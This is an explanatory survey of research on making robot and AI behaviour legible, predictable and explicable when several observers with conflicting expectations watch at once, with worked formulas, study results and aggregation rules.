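# Acting predictably for many observers whose expectations of an AI conflict

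## What observers expect of an AI, and how their expectations conflict

Robots, self-driving cars and shared software assistants often act in front of several people at once. Each of these people is an observer, meaning someone who sees the AI's behaviour or feels its effects and forms expectations about it, whether or not they are using it. Much of the research on making machines behave as people expect considers a single observer. When there are two or more, their expectations can conflict, so that behaviour that suits one person surprises, misleads or annoys another.

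A delivery robot might roll down a hospital corridor towards two people who expect it to pass on different sides. One grew up passing others on the left and expects the robot to keep to its left, while the other grew up passing on the right and expects it to keep to its right. Whichever side the robot takes, one of them will guess wrong and step into its path, and if it stops to be safe, it will do what neither of them expected.

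Suppose some friends are planning a weekend in a group chat that includes an AI assistant. One of them writes that the museum is open on Mondays. It is closed on Mondays, and the assistant has the opening hours. One member added the assistant so that it would volunteer facts like this. Another considers unrequested corrections intrusive and wants the assistant to stay silent until someone addresses it by name. The assistant can't meet both expectations, because it must either post the correction or withhold it.

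The people in the corridor all want to get past and differ only in what they think the robot will do. The friends in the chat might both know exactly what the assistant will do and still disagree about what it should do. This difference affects what can be done about each case.

### Predictable, legible, explicable

Roboticists have several easily confused terms for behaviour that fits what people expect. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two of them, and much later work starts from that distinction. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer who knows the AI's goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour.

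A single reach shows why the two can come apart. Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a bottle, and a mug stands just to the left of the bottle. The most predictable path is the straight line from hand to bottle, because people generally assume that whoever has a goal will go about it efficiently. But for the first half of that line the hand is travelling towards the mug almost as much as towards the bottle, and someone who doesn't know which object the robot is after can't tell. The most legible path swings out to the right early on. It is longer, and it makes the mug an implausible target almost at once. (Dragan and her co-authors turned this into a formula that gives the early part of the movement the most weight.)

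Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) explain why the detour works in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. A movement communicates a goal when it is odd enough that the observer looks for an explanation, and the true goal explains it.

This trade-off for one observer becomes a conflict when two people are at the table. The colleague who asked for the bottle already knows the goal, so the swing to the right looks like a fault to her. The colleague who has just walked in needs the swing to work out the goal. The best path is different for each of them, even though they share a culture and have the same view of the arm.

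Motion can be legible without being predictable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot arm can make its target obvious and still startle people on the way there by jittering or abruptly changing its route.

The third term, explicability, concerns what an observer believes about the machine itself. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines it as how closely a plan matches what the observer expects, given a known goal. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid of cells, and the observer expects it to go straight to its destination. A roundabout route is better because the robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall, but that route is inexplicable to someone who has not thought about the arm.

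*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes legibility, predictability and explicability by what each assumes about the observer. Work on legibility assumes that she is weighing several possibilities, one of which is true. Work on predictability assumes that she has a single, correct picture of the robot. Work on explicability also assumes a single picture, but allows that it may be wrong.

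Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "predictability". Chakraborti and his co-authors use the word more narrowly than Dragan does, for whether the observer can tell which of the remaining plans the robot will carry out. In their sense, a robot with two equally short routes round a table is explicable on either route but unpredictable until it commits to one. Dragan's broader sense is more useful for asking whether behaviour fits what somebody expected.

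A planner that aims at any of these properties needs an observer model, which is the AI's representation of what an observer can see, believes and will infer. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) give the observer model the same structure as the agent's model of itself but different contents, and aim to keep the distance between the two small. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, the models can differ in the agent's beliefs, goals, capabilities and rewards, as well as in what the observer can perceive and how much planning she can do in her head. An AI with five observers has five such distances to keep small, and an action that reduces one may increase another.

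### What the AI will do and what it ought to do

All three notions deal with predictive expectations, or what an observer believes the AI will do. The quarrel in the group chat is about normative expectations, or what an observer believes the AI ought to do. A person can hold one without the other. For example, the friend who dislikes corrections may be certain that the assistant is about to make one.

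It is not always easy to tell an expectation from a preference. Chakraborti and his co-authors give the example of a robot that might vacuum while people are asleep. A resident may object because she doesn't want the noise, or she may be surprised because she never supposed that anyone would design a robot to vacuum at odd hours. They add that people asked about their expectations may well report their preferences instead, and they suspect that the distinction may make no difference to the planning algorithm. With one observer that may be right, since the robot should wait until morning either way. It is harder to accept with several observers, because a notice on the door saying that the robot vacuums at night would prevent surprise but wouldn't help those who object to the noise.

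Philosophers and social scientists have studied this pair of ideas for much longer than roboticists have, and the best-known account is by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, people follow a social norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people conform. The second, which she calls a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

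Her second belief is about other people's beliefs. In her terms, an observer's own view of what ought to happen is only a personal normative belief. This simpler notion is usually the one that matters when someone judges a robot, and it is what "normative expectation" means when the subject is an AI and its observers. But beliefs about other people's beliefs are useful for understanding groups. Each of the friends might privately welcome the assistant's corrections but suppose that the others would find them rude, and so each might ask it to keep quiet. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. The resulting conflict is only apparent, and it ends as soon as people say what they want.

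Some shared patterns of behaviour need hardly any sense of obligation. A convention is a way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention gives the example of everyone in the United States driving on the right. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everyone does them. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as solutions to a coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the simplest version, in which two people each choose between two options, and both do well if their choices match and badly if they don't. Left and right are equally good as long as everybody picks the same one.

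Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a convention depends entirely on mutual expectations. A devout man who wears a skullcap because of his compact with God, and would wear it if nobody else did, is not following a convention. People who follow a convention also share an interest, as drivers do in arriving alive. Social norms, she argues, arise where interests conflict and each person would gain by shirking, at the group's expense.

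Observers of a shared machine will often agree that they need a common signal but disagree about which one. Bicchieri imagines two parties who need a common signalling code, red or blue. Each prefers a different code but would rather use the other's than fail to communicate. If they settle on red, the one who preferred blue has made a sacrifice, and if her partner carelessly signals in blue she feels doubly wronged. Two warehouse crews sharing one robot could be in this position if they agree that it should give one signal before turning. One crew might want a beep and the other a flashing light, and each would like the other crew to adapt.

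Passing in a corridor is much closer to Lewis's pure case, but less orderly than driving. Drivers have lane markings, traffic lights and a legal code. In a corridor, local custom determines which side people keep to and how close is too close, according to *ACME* (2026), a dataset of robots moving among people in several cultures. In Japan, where cars drive on the left, pedestrians in subway stations also pass on the left, according to *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019).

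Keeping to the customary side is different from being legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) partly separates the two by having a robot signal early and clearly which side it will take, while the experimenters pick that side at random. The robot is easy to read but breaks the local custom about half the time. A robot can also follow the custom without being legible, if it moves to the customary side too late for anyone to anticipate it.

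### Where the conflicts come from

Observers' expectations of an AI can conflict because the observers see different parts of its behaviour, hold different beliefs about it, follow different norms, or want different things. Real cases mix these causes, but identifying them is still useful because giving observers information resolves only some of the conflicts.

The most mechanical source of conflict is that observers see different parts of what an AI does. Suppose a robot waiter crosses a restaurant while the diners at each table try to work out whether the food is for them. Diners by the kitchen see the start of the trip, and diners behind a pillar see the end. If the robot's movement makes its destination clear during only one stretch, diners who can't see that stretch don't learn where it is going. In principle, giving them the information they missed would solve the problem completely.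 But the robot can't easily do this through movement, which informs only the people who are looking at it.

Observers who see the same behavior can interpret it differently because they hold different beliefs about the AI. In an office scenario that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, a floor manager watches a robot that runs errands and thinks it is probably fetching coffee or delivering mail. The robot then takes a turn that rules out the mail, because it can't move back up its grid. A technician who knew that coffee and mail were its only tasks would conclude that it was fetching coffee. The manager, who doesn't know the full list, thinks it might also be emptying the bins, doing something she has never heard of, or broken down. Telling her the list would resolve the disagreement.

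Telling observers in advance what a robot will do starts to fail as a remedy when their expectations are norms, and how badly it fails depends on the kind of norm. If the two walkers in the corridor care only about not colliding, a sign saying that the robot always keeps right is enough, provided both read it in time. The walker who usually passes on the left only has to give up a habit. But suppose the dispute is over how close a robot may decently come to an elderly patient. Someone who thinks half a metre is disrespectful will no longer be surprised once she learns that the robot always leaves half a metre, but she will still object.

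Information alone cannot remove a conflict between what people want. Once the friends in the chat understand one another's wishes, one still wants corrections and the other still wants quiet. Information can even make matters worse. Yammanuru and colleagues consider robots watched by both partners and opponents. A path that reveals the robot's goal helps its partners, but it harms the robot's purpose when opponents see it, so the operators don't want to inform every observer.

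### Three ways to respond

Designers can have the AI choose one act for all its observers, have it act differently toward different people, or change what people expect.

An AI often has to choose a single act, since a robot has one body and a shared thread has one next message. It could do what most observers expect, avoid the worst surprise to any one observer, or let the person in charge decide. Such procedures, known as aggregation rules, can give different answers from the same set of expectations. Averaging can produce an act nobody expected, as when some people expect a robot to pass on the left, others expect it to pass on the right, and it drives down the middle of the corridor. Chakraborti and his co-authors note that researchers often learn what "the human" expects from the pooled judgments of a crowd. They doubt how useful the result is for any one person, because people's expectations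 about tasks (as opposed to simple movements) vary so much.

An AI can avoid the compromise by acting differently toward different people, if they are far enough apart. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) describes a robot that consults a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, about how to pass pedestrians. Its written instructions tell it to move to the right when passing a person, and an operator can change "right" to "left" in a country where people walk on the left. That change doesn't help when two people with different habits are in the same corridor. The assistant in the chat could treat each member differently by sending the museum's hours privately to the one who wants them. But the other members would then be planning a trip without a fact that one of them has, which may be worse than either a correction or silence.

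An AI can also try to change what observers expect. A robot can carry an arrow or announce its turn, and an assistant joining a group can post a note about when it will speak. If an observer's picture of the AI is wrong, the AI can explain the difference until she agrees that its plan was the best one under the circumstances. Researchers call this model reconciliation. If the robot can't carry out the plan she expected, such communication is the only option left. People also adjust without any explanation. Chakraborti and his co-authors suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a machine's quirks, but will still need legible and predictable behaviour, because even someone who understands a robot perfectly has to know which way it is about to turn. Getting used to a machine takes time, though, and many people in a hospital corridor are there for the first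 time.

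## Planning a movement that several watchers can read

To choose a movement that suits several people, a robot needs to estimate what each of them will conclude from the movement. Roboticists usually base this estimate on the legibility score that Dragan and her co-authors devised for a single observer with a perfect view. Later researchers adapted the score to people who see the robot from one side or see only part of its route, and then to groups.

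### The legibility score

Researchers quantify the efficiency that people expect of a robot by giving each path a cost, typically half the squared speed added up over the movement. For a movement of fixed duration, the lowest-cost path between two points is a straight line at constant speed. In this model, the observer expects a robot heading for a particular goal to take a given path with probability proportional to exp(−cost), so each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

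While she is still guessing, the observer has seen only the first part of the path, from the start S to the robot's present position Q. She has to judge how well that part fits each possible goal G. In principle this means adding up the probabilities of all the ways in which the robot could carry on from Q to G, but the calculation becomes simple if only the cheapest continuation counts:

fit with G = exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from Q to G]) ÷ exp(−[cheapest cost from S to G])

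The fit is therefore 1 if going to G by way of Q takes no more effort than going there directly, and it shrinks as the extra effort grows. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to turn the fits into probabilities. She multiplies each goal's fit by how likely she thought that goal was beforehand, then divides by the sum of these products for all the goals.

Suppose a robot could be going to either of two tables, and the observer thinks them equally likely. Reaching either table from the start takes 10 units of effort. The robot makes a movement that takes 4 units. From its new position, reaching the first table would take another 6 units and reaching the second another 8. Going to the first table by this route takes 10 units in all, so no effort is wasted and the fit is exp(0), or 1. Going to the second takes 12, which is 2 more than necessary, so the fit is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The observer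 therefore gives the first table a probability of 1 ÷ 1.135, or about 0.88.

By the same arithmetic, a robot can make its goal clearer by exaggerating its movement. Suppose it swings away from the second table, so that the movement uses 5 units and leaves 6 to the first table and 10 to the second. It has now wasted 1 unit if it is going to the first table, but 5 if it is going to the second. The fits are 0.37 and 0.007, so the probability of the first table rises to 0.98, which removes most of the remaining doubt.

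The result depends only on the difference between the two amounts of waste, so a planner that maximises nothing else may keep widening the swing. In simulations by Yammanuru and colleagues, the optimiser drew increasingly extreme curves as it ran from 80 rounds to 1,000. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) guarded against this with a "trust region", a limit that keeps the movement from becoming too surprising.

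The last step is to average the observer's belief in the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. If the movement lasts for a time T, the usual weight at time t is T − t:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal at time t) · (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

With this weighting, the first half of the movement counts for three quarters of the score. If the observer stays at 0.5 for the first half of the trip and at 0.88 afterwards, the path scores about 0.60. If she reaches 0.88 after only a quarter of the trip, it scores 0.71. (The "goal" need not be a place. In a corridor it can be the side on which the robot will pass, which *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* treats separately from the robot's destination.)

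### What each observer can see

Someone sitting beside a robot arm may hardly notice a swing to the right, because she sees the arm moving mostly towards or away from her. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) deals with this by projecting the path onto the flat image that the observer sees and computing the cost function in that image. In one example, an observer looks from the side at two bottles while the robot reaches for the farther one. That bottle appears higher in her view, so the planner exaggerates the movement upwards instead of to the right. The upward path has the same cost as the swing to the right and is easier for her to read, but it is less legible to an observer who can see the whole scene in depth.

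Nikolaidis and his co-authors tested the method on videos of a simulated arm. People guessed the arm's goal correctly 20% of the time when they watched the ordinary legible movement, and 44% of the time when the movement was planned for their viewpoint. They were still wrong more often than right. The paper suggests that from some viewpoints the arm alone may not be enough and the robot should also use its head and torso.

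The same paper considers what happens when a barrier hides the robot for part of its route. The observer still knows how much time has passed and can keep revising her guess, but nothing the robot does out of sight affects that guess. The planner therefore sends the robot straight through the hidden stretch and exaggerates its motion only where she can see it. In a test with 94 participants, this planner moved a dot representing the robot past a small window in the hidden area, while a planner that ignored the barrier took a wider route that missed the window. People who saw the robot pass the window scored higher on a measure that combined correct guesses with confidence, and most of the difference arose while the robot was behind the barrier.

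In a restaurant, diners face different ways, and much of a waiter's route may lie behind them. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, gave each point in the room a visibility for each observer:

V = max(1 − |θ| ÷ (F/2), 0)

Here θ is the angle between the observer's line of sight and the direction from her to the robot, and F is the width of her field of view, which they set at 120 degrees. The robot's visibility is 1 when it is straight ahead, 0.5 when it is 30 degrees to one side, and 0 at 60 degrees or more.

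They then replaced the early weighting with this visibility:

legibility for observer O = (1/T) ∫ P(true goal at time t) · V(O, robot's position at time t) dt

They also changed how the observer infers the goal. A diner who looks up late has not seen the earlier part of the route, so her guess depends only on where the robot is now, where it started and where the tables are. Dividing by the full duration T makes time out of her sight count as zero. If she sees the robot for half the trip, and throughout that half it is 30 degrees off centre and she gives the right table a probability of 0.88, the path scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.22. A planner can raise this score by choosing positions that make the robot's goal clearer or by keeping the robot where she can see it.

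### Five seats and a robot waiter

Taylor and her co-authors tested paths of this kind with 300 people online. The participants watched videos of a robot waiter going to one of two tables in a simulated restaurant. Each video showed the scene from one of five seats around one of the tables. The seats faced different ways, so the robot was in view for the whole trip from some seats and for less than half of it from others.

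The researchers chose six paths for each table. Each of the five seats had a path tailored to it, and the sixth path was a baseline for an observer who sees everything. Every participant watched every path from every seat, 60 videos in all, while using a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching. The video played only while they held the slider.

The study used three measures. The "envelope of readiness" is the share of the path taken up by the final unbroken stretch in which the observer has the right answer. It matters to a waiter because a diner should be ready when the food arrives. "Clarity" is the observer's average confidence in the right table over the path. A "moment of confusion" occurs each time an observer moves the slider away from the middle and then back to within 5% of it.

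The tailored paths helped the people with the poorest views of the robot. From the worst seat, the robot was in sight for 25% of the baseline path to either table, and for 43% or 44% of the tailored one. People in this seat and the next-worst were ready for longer and had a clearer idea of the robot's goal, whichever table it was serving. People in the middle seat benefited when the robot came to their table but were somewhat less clear about its goal when it went to the other one. Tailoring did not help people in the two seats with the fullest views when the robot was coming to their table.

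One reason may be that the two parts of the score can conflict. For the seat with the fullest view, the visibility term drew the robot towards the centre of the diner's gaze while the goal term pushed it away from the midline between the tables, so its path was less exaggerated. Taylor and her co-authors suggest that for such seats it might be better to count the robot only as in view or out of view, though this could produce abrupt turns at the edge of a diner's view.

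Yammanuru and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a simulation where one observer could see only a limited region. The path most legible to someone with a full view bypassed this region and scored 0.333 for her. A straight line scored 0.440, and the path from their planner, which took her region into account, scored 0.452. The gain over the straight line was small because any path that stayed in her view for long also headed towards the wrong goals.

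When the robot went to the other table, diners often understood a path tailored to someone else's seat at their table less well than one tailored to their own. When the robot came to their own table, follow-up tests showed no reliable differences of this kind.

When two diners sat at equal angles on either side of the targeted seat, the one who could see more of the room consistently did better. A planner therefore has to know what each person can see of the room. It can't treat neighbours as a cluster and assume that a diner sitting close to the targeted one will do nearly as well.

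### Heading and timing

Tailoring also added some confusion for the people it was meant to help. When the robot was coming to the observer's own table, the average number of moments of confusion rose from 0.34 to 0.59 at the seat with the poorest view, from 0.38 to 0.81 at the next, and from 0.18 to 0.31 even at the seat with the fullest view.

Taylor and colleagues think the formula doesn't match the cues people use. It estimates the robot's goal from path efficiency, which depends on how far the robot has come and how far it still has to go. At the seat with the poorest view, many of the moments of confusion came just after a sharp turn. The robot was nearer to the diner's table than to the other one throughout, so the formula gave the right table a high probability. But after the turn, the direction the robot faced may have made it look as though it was about to go past.

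When the researchers asked participants how they had worked out which table the robot was approaching, 158 mentioned its direction of movement, 92 mentioned its eyes or where it was looking, and only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. The most common complaint was sudden changes of direction, with 89 mentions. When asked how they would make their own path clear as the server, 156 said they would use eye contact or gaze, and 88 said they would walk straight to the table, which is the opposite of exaggerating. People do not always know what they are responding to, and a robot's face draws attention to its eyes, but the comments agree with the slider data that heading matters. The researchers propose adding heading to the model of the observer.

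*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a planner that does compare directions. It first predicts the short path the robot would ordinarily take towards each person nearby. It then looks for a movement whose direction at each moment resembles the path to the target person and differs from the paths to everyone else. The comparison ignores stretches outside the target person's field of view, and the planner separately favours routes that stay within it. It continually recalculates the route, so if the person turns her head, the robot can change course to remain visible. The researchers ran the planner on a real Pepper robot in their laboratory, using a camera to estimate where people were and which way the target was facing.

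Amirian and his co-authors tested the planner's legibility online with 132 people, who watched videos of a simulated restaurant and said whether the robot was coming to them or to someone else. On a score from 0 to 1 that favoured early correct answers, the confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary one. The advantage came in the first half of the trip, and by the third quarter there was no significant difference. The viewer was the person being approached in some videos and a bystander in others, but they report a single score for each planner, so their figures don't show whether both kinds of viewer benefited. The planner considers only the target's field of view, which gives some reason to doubt that bystanders did. They also acknowledge that the robot can zigzag as it avoids paths that resemble those to other people.

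The emphasis on early clarity may be a mistake when a robot has to cross a whole room. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, analysed the restaurant data in more detail and found that later moments in a path affected people's understanding more than earlier ones, even when the path was unambiguous. That finding is hard to reconcile with a formula that puts three quarters of the weight on the first half.

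Taylor then tested early against late legibility with 32 people and a wheeled Fetch robot that moved between six goals. Some routes began in an area where the robot could not easily show which goal it was heading for. On these routes, people were confident of the goal for longer when the robot made its legible movements later, whether or not they were doing another task at the same time. Taylor concludes that legible movement works only in certain zones of a room, and that elsewhere the robot should focus on not suggesting the wrong goal. This complicates planning for a group, because one person may be able to see the zone where the robot can make its goal clear while another is facing away from it.

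### Averaging over the group

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, proposed planning a robot's movement for all its observers at once. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, describes the work more fully, starting with a robot bartender. In groups of three, 33 people held out cups while a Baxter robot poured water into them in random order. The robot's movements were predictable, legible, or a hybrid of the two that followed hand-written rules. Under these rules, it reached directly for a cup closely surrounded by other cups, and swung wide when there were other cups on only one side. In earlier trials, people had found wide movements confusing when the cups were less than 50 centimetres apart.

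Legible movement alone did not lead to significantly fewer wrong guesses or faster reactions than predictable movement, but the hybrid did lead to faster reactions. Legible movement tended to help people recognise that the robot was coming to them, but hardly helped them recognise that it was serving someone else.

Faria's remedy was to compute the legibility score separately in each person's view, using the projection method of Nikolaidis and his co-authors, and then take the average:

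group legibility = (1/N) × (score for observer 1 + … + score for observer N)

The planner starts with an initial path and works out which small change would improve the score in each observer's view. It converts these changes back into room coordinates, averages them with equal weight for every observer, adjusts the path and repeats. Faria argues that without knowing in advance whose view is most informative, unequal weights might favour someone with a poor view and make the path worse for the group. Faria also says that equal weights guarantee that the movement stays in everyone's field of view. This held in Faria's simulations, but it doesn't follow from the formula, since the average can rise when one person loses sight of the robot if the others gain enough.

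In those simulations, three observers watched a robot reach for one of three objects on a table. Faria compared each group path with the three paths planned for individual observers, and the group path had the higher average legibility in 25 of 36 comparisons. Faria attributes the other 11 to one observer having an especially good view that equal weighting failed to exploit. That can't be the whole explanation, because no path can have a higher average than the highest possible one. In those cases, the search must have stopped before finding the best path.

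In the main experiment, 315 online participants watched from one of three sides of a table as a simulated robot reached for a soda can, a rubber duck or a telephone. Some saw group paths and the rest saw paths planned for a single viewpoint. For each movement they watched clips of 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and after each clip they guessed the object and rated their confidence.

| Measure | Group path | Single-viewpoint paths |
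|---|---|---|
| Average rating of clearness | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Average time to a correct prediction | 10.2 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Needed only the 6-second clip, among correct predictions | 79.6% | 68.5% |
| Needed the 18-second clip, among correct predictions | 10.8% | 21.5% |

All these differences were statistically significant, although the average time saved was modest, at about a second. Some people who saw the single-viewpoint paths said that the arm seemed to pass the right object or change direction suddenly. The experiment supports planning for the group over planning for one person and letting everyone watch. But because Faria pooled the results for all three single-viewpoint planners before comparing them with the group planner, it doesn't show how much an individual gives up when she gets the group path instead of one made for her,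 or whether the person with the worst view was among those who gained.

Yammanuru and colleagues built a more flexible planner in 2026. For each observer, it scores only the part of the path that she can see. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. It also divides by the number of people who can see the robot at each point, so that a stretch of the path doesn't dominate the total merely because a crowd is watching. A weight can be negative if the robot should hide its goal from that observer. All the tests were simulations with stationary observers, and those with two observers always paired a friendly one with a hostile one. They don't show how the planner would balance two people who both want to understand the robot.

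### Adding scores or protecting the worst-placed observer

Suppose a robot can take either of two paths past two observers. Path P scores 0.9 for one observer and 0.3 for the other, while path Q scores 0.55 for both. Adding the scores gives 1.2 for P and 1.1 for Q, so a planner that maximises the sum picks P. Faria's average gives the same answer, because dividing both totals by two doesn't change their order. A planner that protects the worst-off observer compares only each path's lowest score, 0.3 for P and 0.55 for Q, and picks Q.

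Taylor and colleagues argue that neither rule is good enough. If a planner adds the scores of people with good and bad views, it may neglect the diner facing the wall because it can gain more points by making the robot's movement clear to someone who can see the whole room. But if it gives too much weight to the most restricted view, it can make the robot harder to read for everyone who sees well.

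The study's restaurant shows how far this second problem could go. The diner with the poorest view could see the robot for at most 44% of any path tested. Since time out of sight counts as zero, no path in the study could score above 0.44 for her, even if she understood the robot perfectly whenever she saw it. A worst-off rule would therefore tend to plan for her seat. It would select a path that raised her score even slightly, however much that path lowered the other four diners' scores, provided they stayed above hers.

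A planner could instead add the scores but give more weight to the observer with the poor view. In the example of P and Q, Q gets the higher total once the second observer's score has more than 1.4 times the weight of the first's. This avoids the extremes of both rules, but someone has to choose the weight, and the right choice may depend on what each person needs to know. The diner whose food is coming needs to recognise this in time to clear a space, while the others may only need to know not to reach for a plate that isn't theirs.

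The choice of rule also depends on how the planner measures each person's understanding. A diner who sees only the last tenth of the trip, but is certain of the goal throughout that part, scores at most 0.1 on the measure that Taylor and her co-authors use, so a worst-off rule would probably put her first. Yammanuru's planner scores only what she can see, so she would get close to 1 and receive no priority under the same rule. Neither measure is obviously wrong, since the first accounts for the time when the diner had no warning and the second reflects how well the robot used the time when she could see it.

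None of these researchers compared a summing planner with a worst-off planner in front of real observers, so the arguments against each are based on the formulas and on the results when paths favoured one seat.

A better path can sometimes make the choice between rules unnecessary. The CMU Robotics Institute's announcement of Taylor's thesis proposal describes a planned "audience-aware" method that would prioritize different observers at different points along the route. If one diner sees the first half of the trip and another sees the second, the robot can make its goal clear to each in turn. Taylor's finished thesis focused instead on rooms with many possible goals. Its results suggest that the method would work only if each diner's view included a place where legible movement can work. The method would also help little when two people watch the same short stretch from different sides and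 the swing that makes the goal obvious to one is hard for the other to see.

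## Watchers with different beliefs or interests

Two people who see a robot equally well can still expect different plans from it. Suppose an office robot has to take a tablet computer and a cup of coffee from the kitchen to someone's desk. One person expects it to carry both on its tray in one trip. Another worries that the coffee will spill on the tablet, and expects two trips. Whichever plan the robot follows, one of them will think it has made a mistake.

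### Distance from the expected plan

Explicability can be expressed as a distance between the robot's plan and the plan an observer expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, studied a delivery task much like this one and combined three distances. The simplest compares the actions in the two plans:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) ÷ (number of different actions in the two plans together)

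The single trip has three actions: load the tablet, load the cup, and carry both to the desk. The two-trip plan has five: load the tablet, carry it to the desk, return to the kitchen, load the cup, and carry the cup to the desk. The two plans contain six different actions between them and share two, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. If the robot makes a single trip, its plan is at distance 0 from what the first person expects and 0.67 from what the second expects. If it makes two trips, the distances are reversed.

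A compromise plan can spread the surprise more evenly, but it can't reduce the total. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so any third plan's distances from the two expected plans must add up to at least 0.67.

Planners typically minimise a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its distance from the expected plan, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes. If a planner added the distances from the two people's expected plans, one trip and two trips would tie on distance. The robot would then make the single trip because it has the lower cost, without considering whether the second person was right about the cup.

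Action distance also ignores order. A car that changes lanes and then switches on its indicator performs the same actions as one that signals first, but only signalling first makes sense to other drivers. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added a distance that compares which steps make later steps possible, and another that compares the situation after each step. They fitted a statistical model that uses all three distances to predict what share of a plan's actions people will find explicable.

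The researchers asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about what they expect of a self-driving car, and built a single observer model from the majority answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. But they split 11 to 9 on whether it should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and by the same margin on how strictly it should move over for a parked emergency vehicle. The researchers excluded both questions from the model, which is reasonable if the aim is to represent a typical driver, but leaves out the expectations that conflict most.

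The resulting plans did well on average. Ten test participants gave the explicable plan a higher mean score than the cheapest plan in all 13 driving problems, although it cost more in seven of them. Averages can't show whether some of the ten would have preferred the cheaper plan. (A robot can also explain itself, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions explanations that fit several possible user models at once.)

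### Planning around what an observer believes

A plan distance compares whole plans, but people revise their beliefs while they watch. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) adds these changing beliefs to the Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. In the ordinary model, an agent chooses an action in its current state, moves to a new state with a known probability, and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. In the observer-aware version, the reward can also depend on what an observer believes about the agent.

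The designer first lists the agent's possible "types", which are the goals, intentions or abilities that the observer thinks it might have. The planner then evaluates a sequence of actions as follows:

1. For each action, it estimates how likely an agent of each type would be to act that way. Better actions for a type are exponentially more likely.
2. It applies Bayes' rule to these likelihoods to update the observer's belief about the agent's type.
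3. It scores the new belief, for example by how close she is to being certain of the true type.
4. It adds up the scores over time, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

In a maze with two possible goals, A and B, an agent heading for A would step south with a probability of about 0.08, and one heading for B with a probability of about 0.05. An observer who thought the goals equally likely and saw the agent choose to step south would raise her probability for A from 0.5 to about 0.62.

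How the agent is scored affects how it behaves. To make the agent's behaviour explicable, Miura and Zilberstein add a type of agent that acts at random, and penalise the agent when the observer suspects it is of that type. They found that plan distance did not fit their framework very well. In the maze, a detour that made the goal clearer also made the agent look more random. When they scored both clarity and explicability, the agent took a smaller detour.

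In one example, a pedestrian at a crosswalk doesn't know whether a self-driving car is aware of her. The car can show most clearly that it is aware of her by braking immediately and coming to a complete stop, well before it needs to.

The framework has only one observer. With several, the planner would need a separate list of types, a starting belief and a way of updating it for each person, and a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the car has noticed her. She thinks it would brake this early with probability 0.8 if it had noticed her and 0.1 if it hadn't, so early braking raises her belief to 0.89. The driver behind can't see her, and starts with a probability of 0.1 that the car is faulty. He thinks a faulty car would brake here with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.2, so the same braking that reassures the pedestrian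 raises his suspicion of a fault to 0.25.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that, even with one observer, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient method of solving it is known. In their tests, an exact method failed to solve the crosswalk problem within the one-hour limit. An approximate method that samples possible futures improved on ordinary behaviour in every problem but one, where ordinary behaviour was already the best. More observers would add beliefs to track in each possible future, but they wouldn't add more futures as long as they only watch.

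That condition is harder to defend for a group. The framework assumes that the observer is passive, that the agent knows how she reasons, and that she sees everything the agent does. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) allows for an observer with a limited view. But people at a crosswalk also watch one another. If one pedestrian steps out, the others may conclude that the car has stopped for them all, regardless of how the car has moved.

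### When one observer should know and another should not

A hospital robot carrying medicines might need to let the nurses know which room it is going to without telling every visitor in the corridor.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, treated this as a planning problem with two observers, one cooperative and one adversarial. Each observer's belief is the set of situations consistent with everything she has observed, without probabilities. The planner tries to ensure that, at the end, the cooperative observer considers few of the agent's goals possible and the adversarial observer considers many possible.

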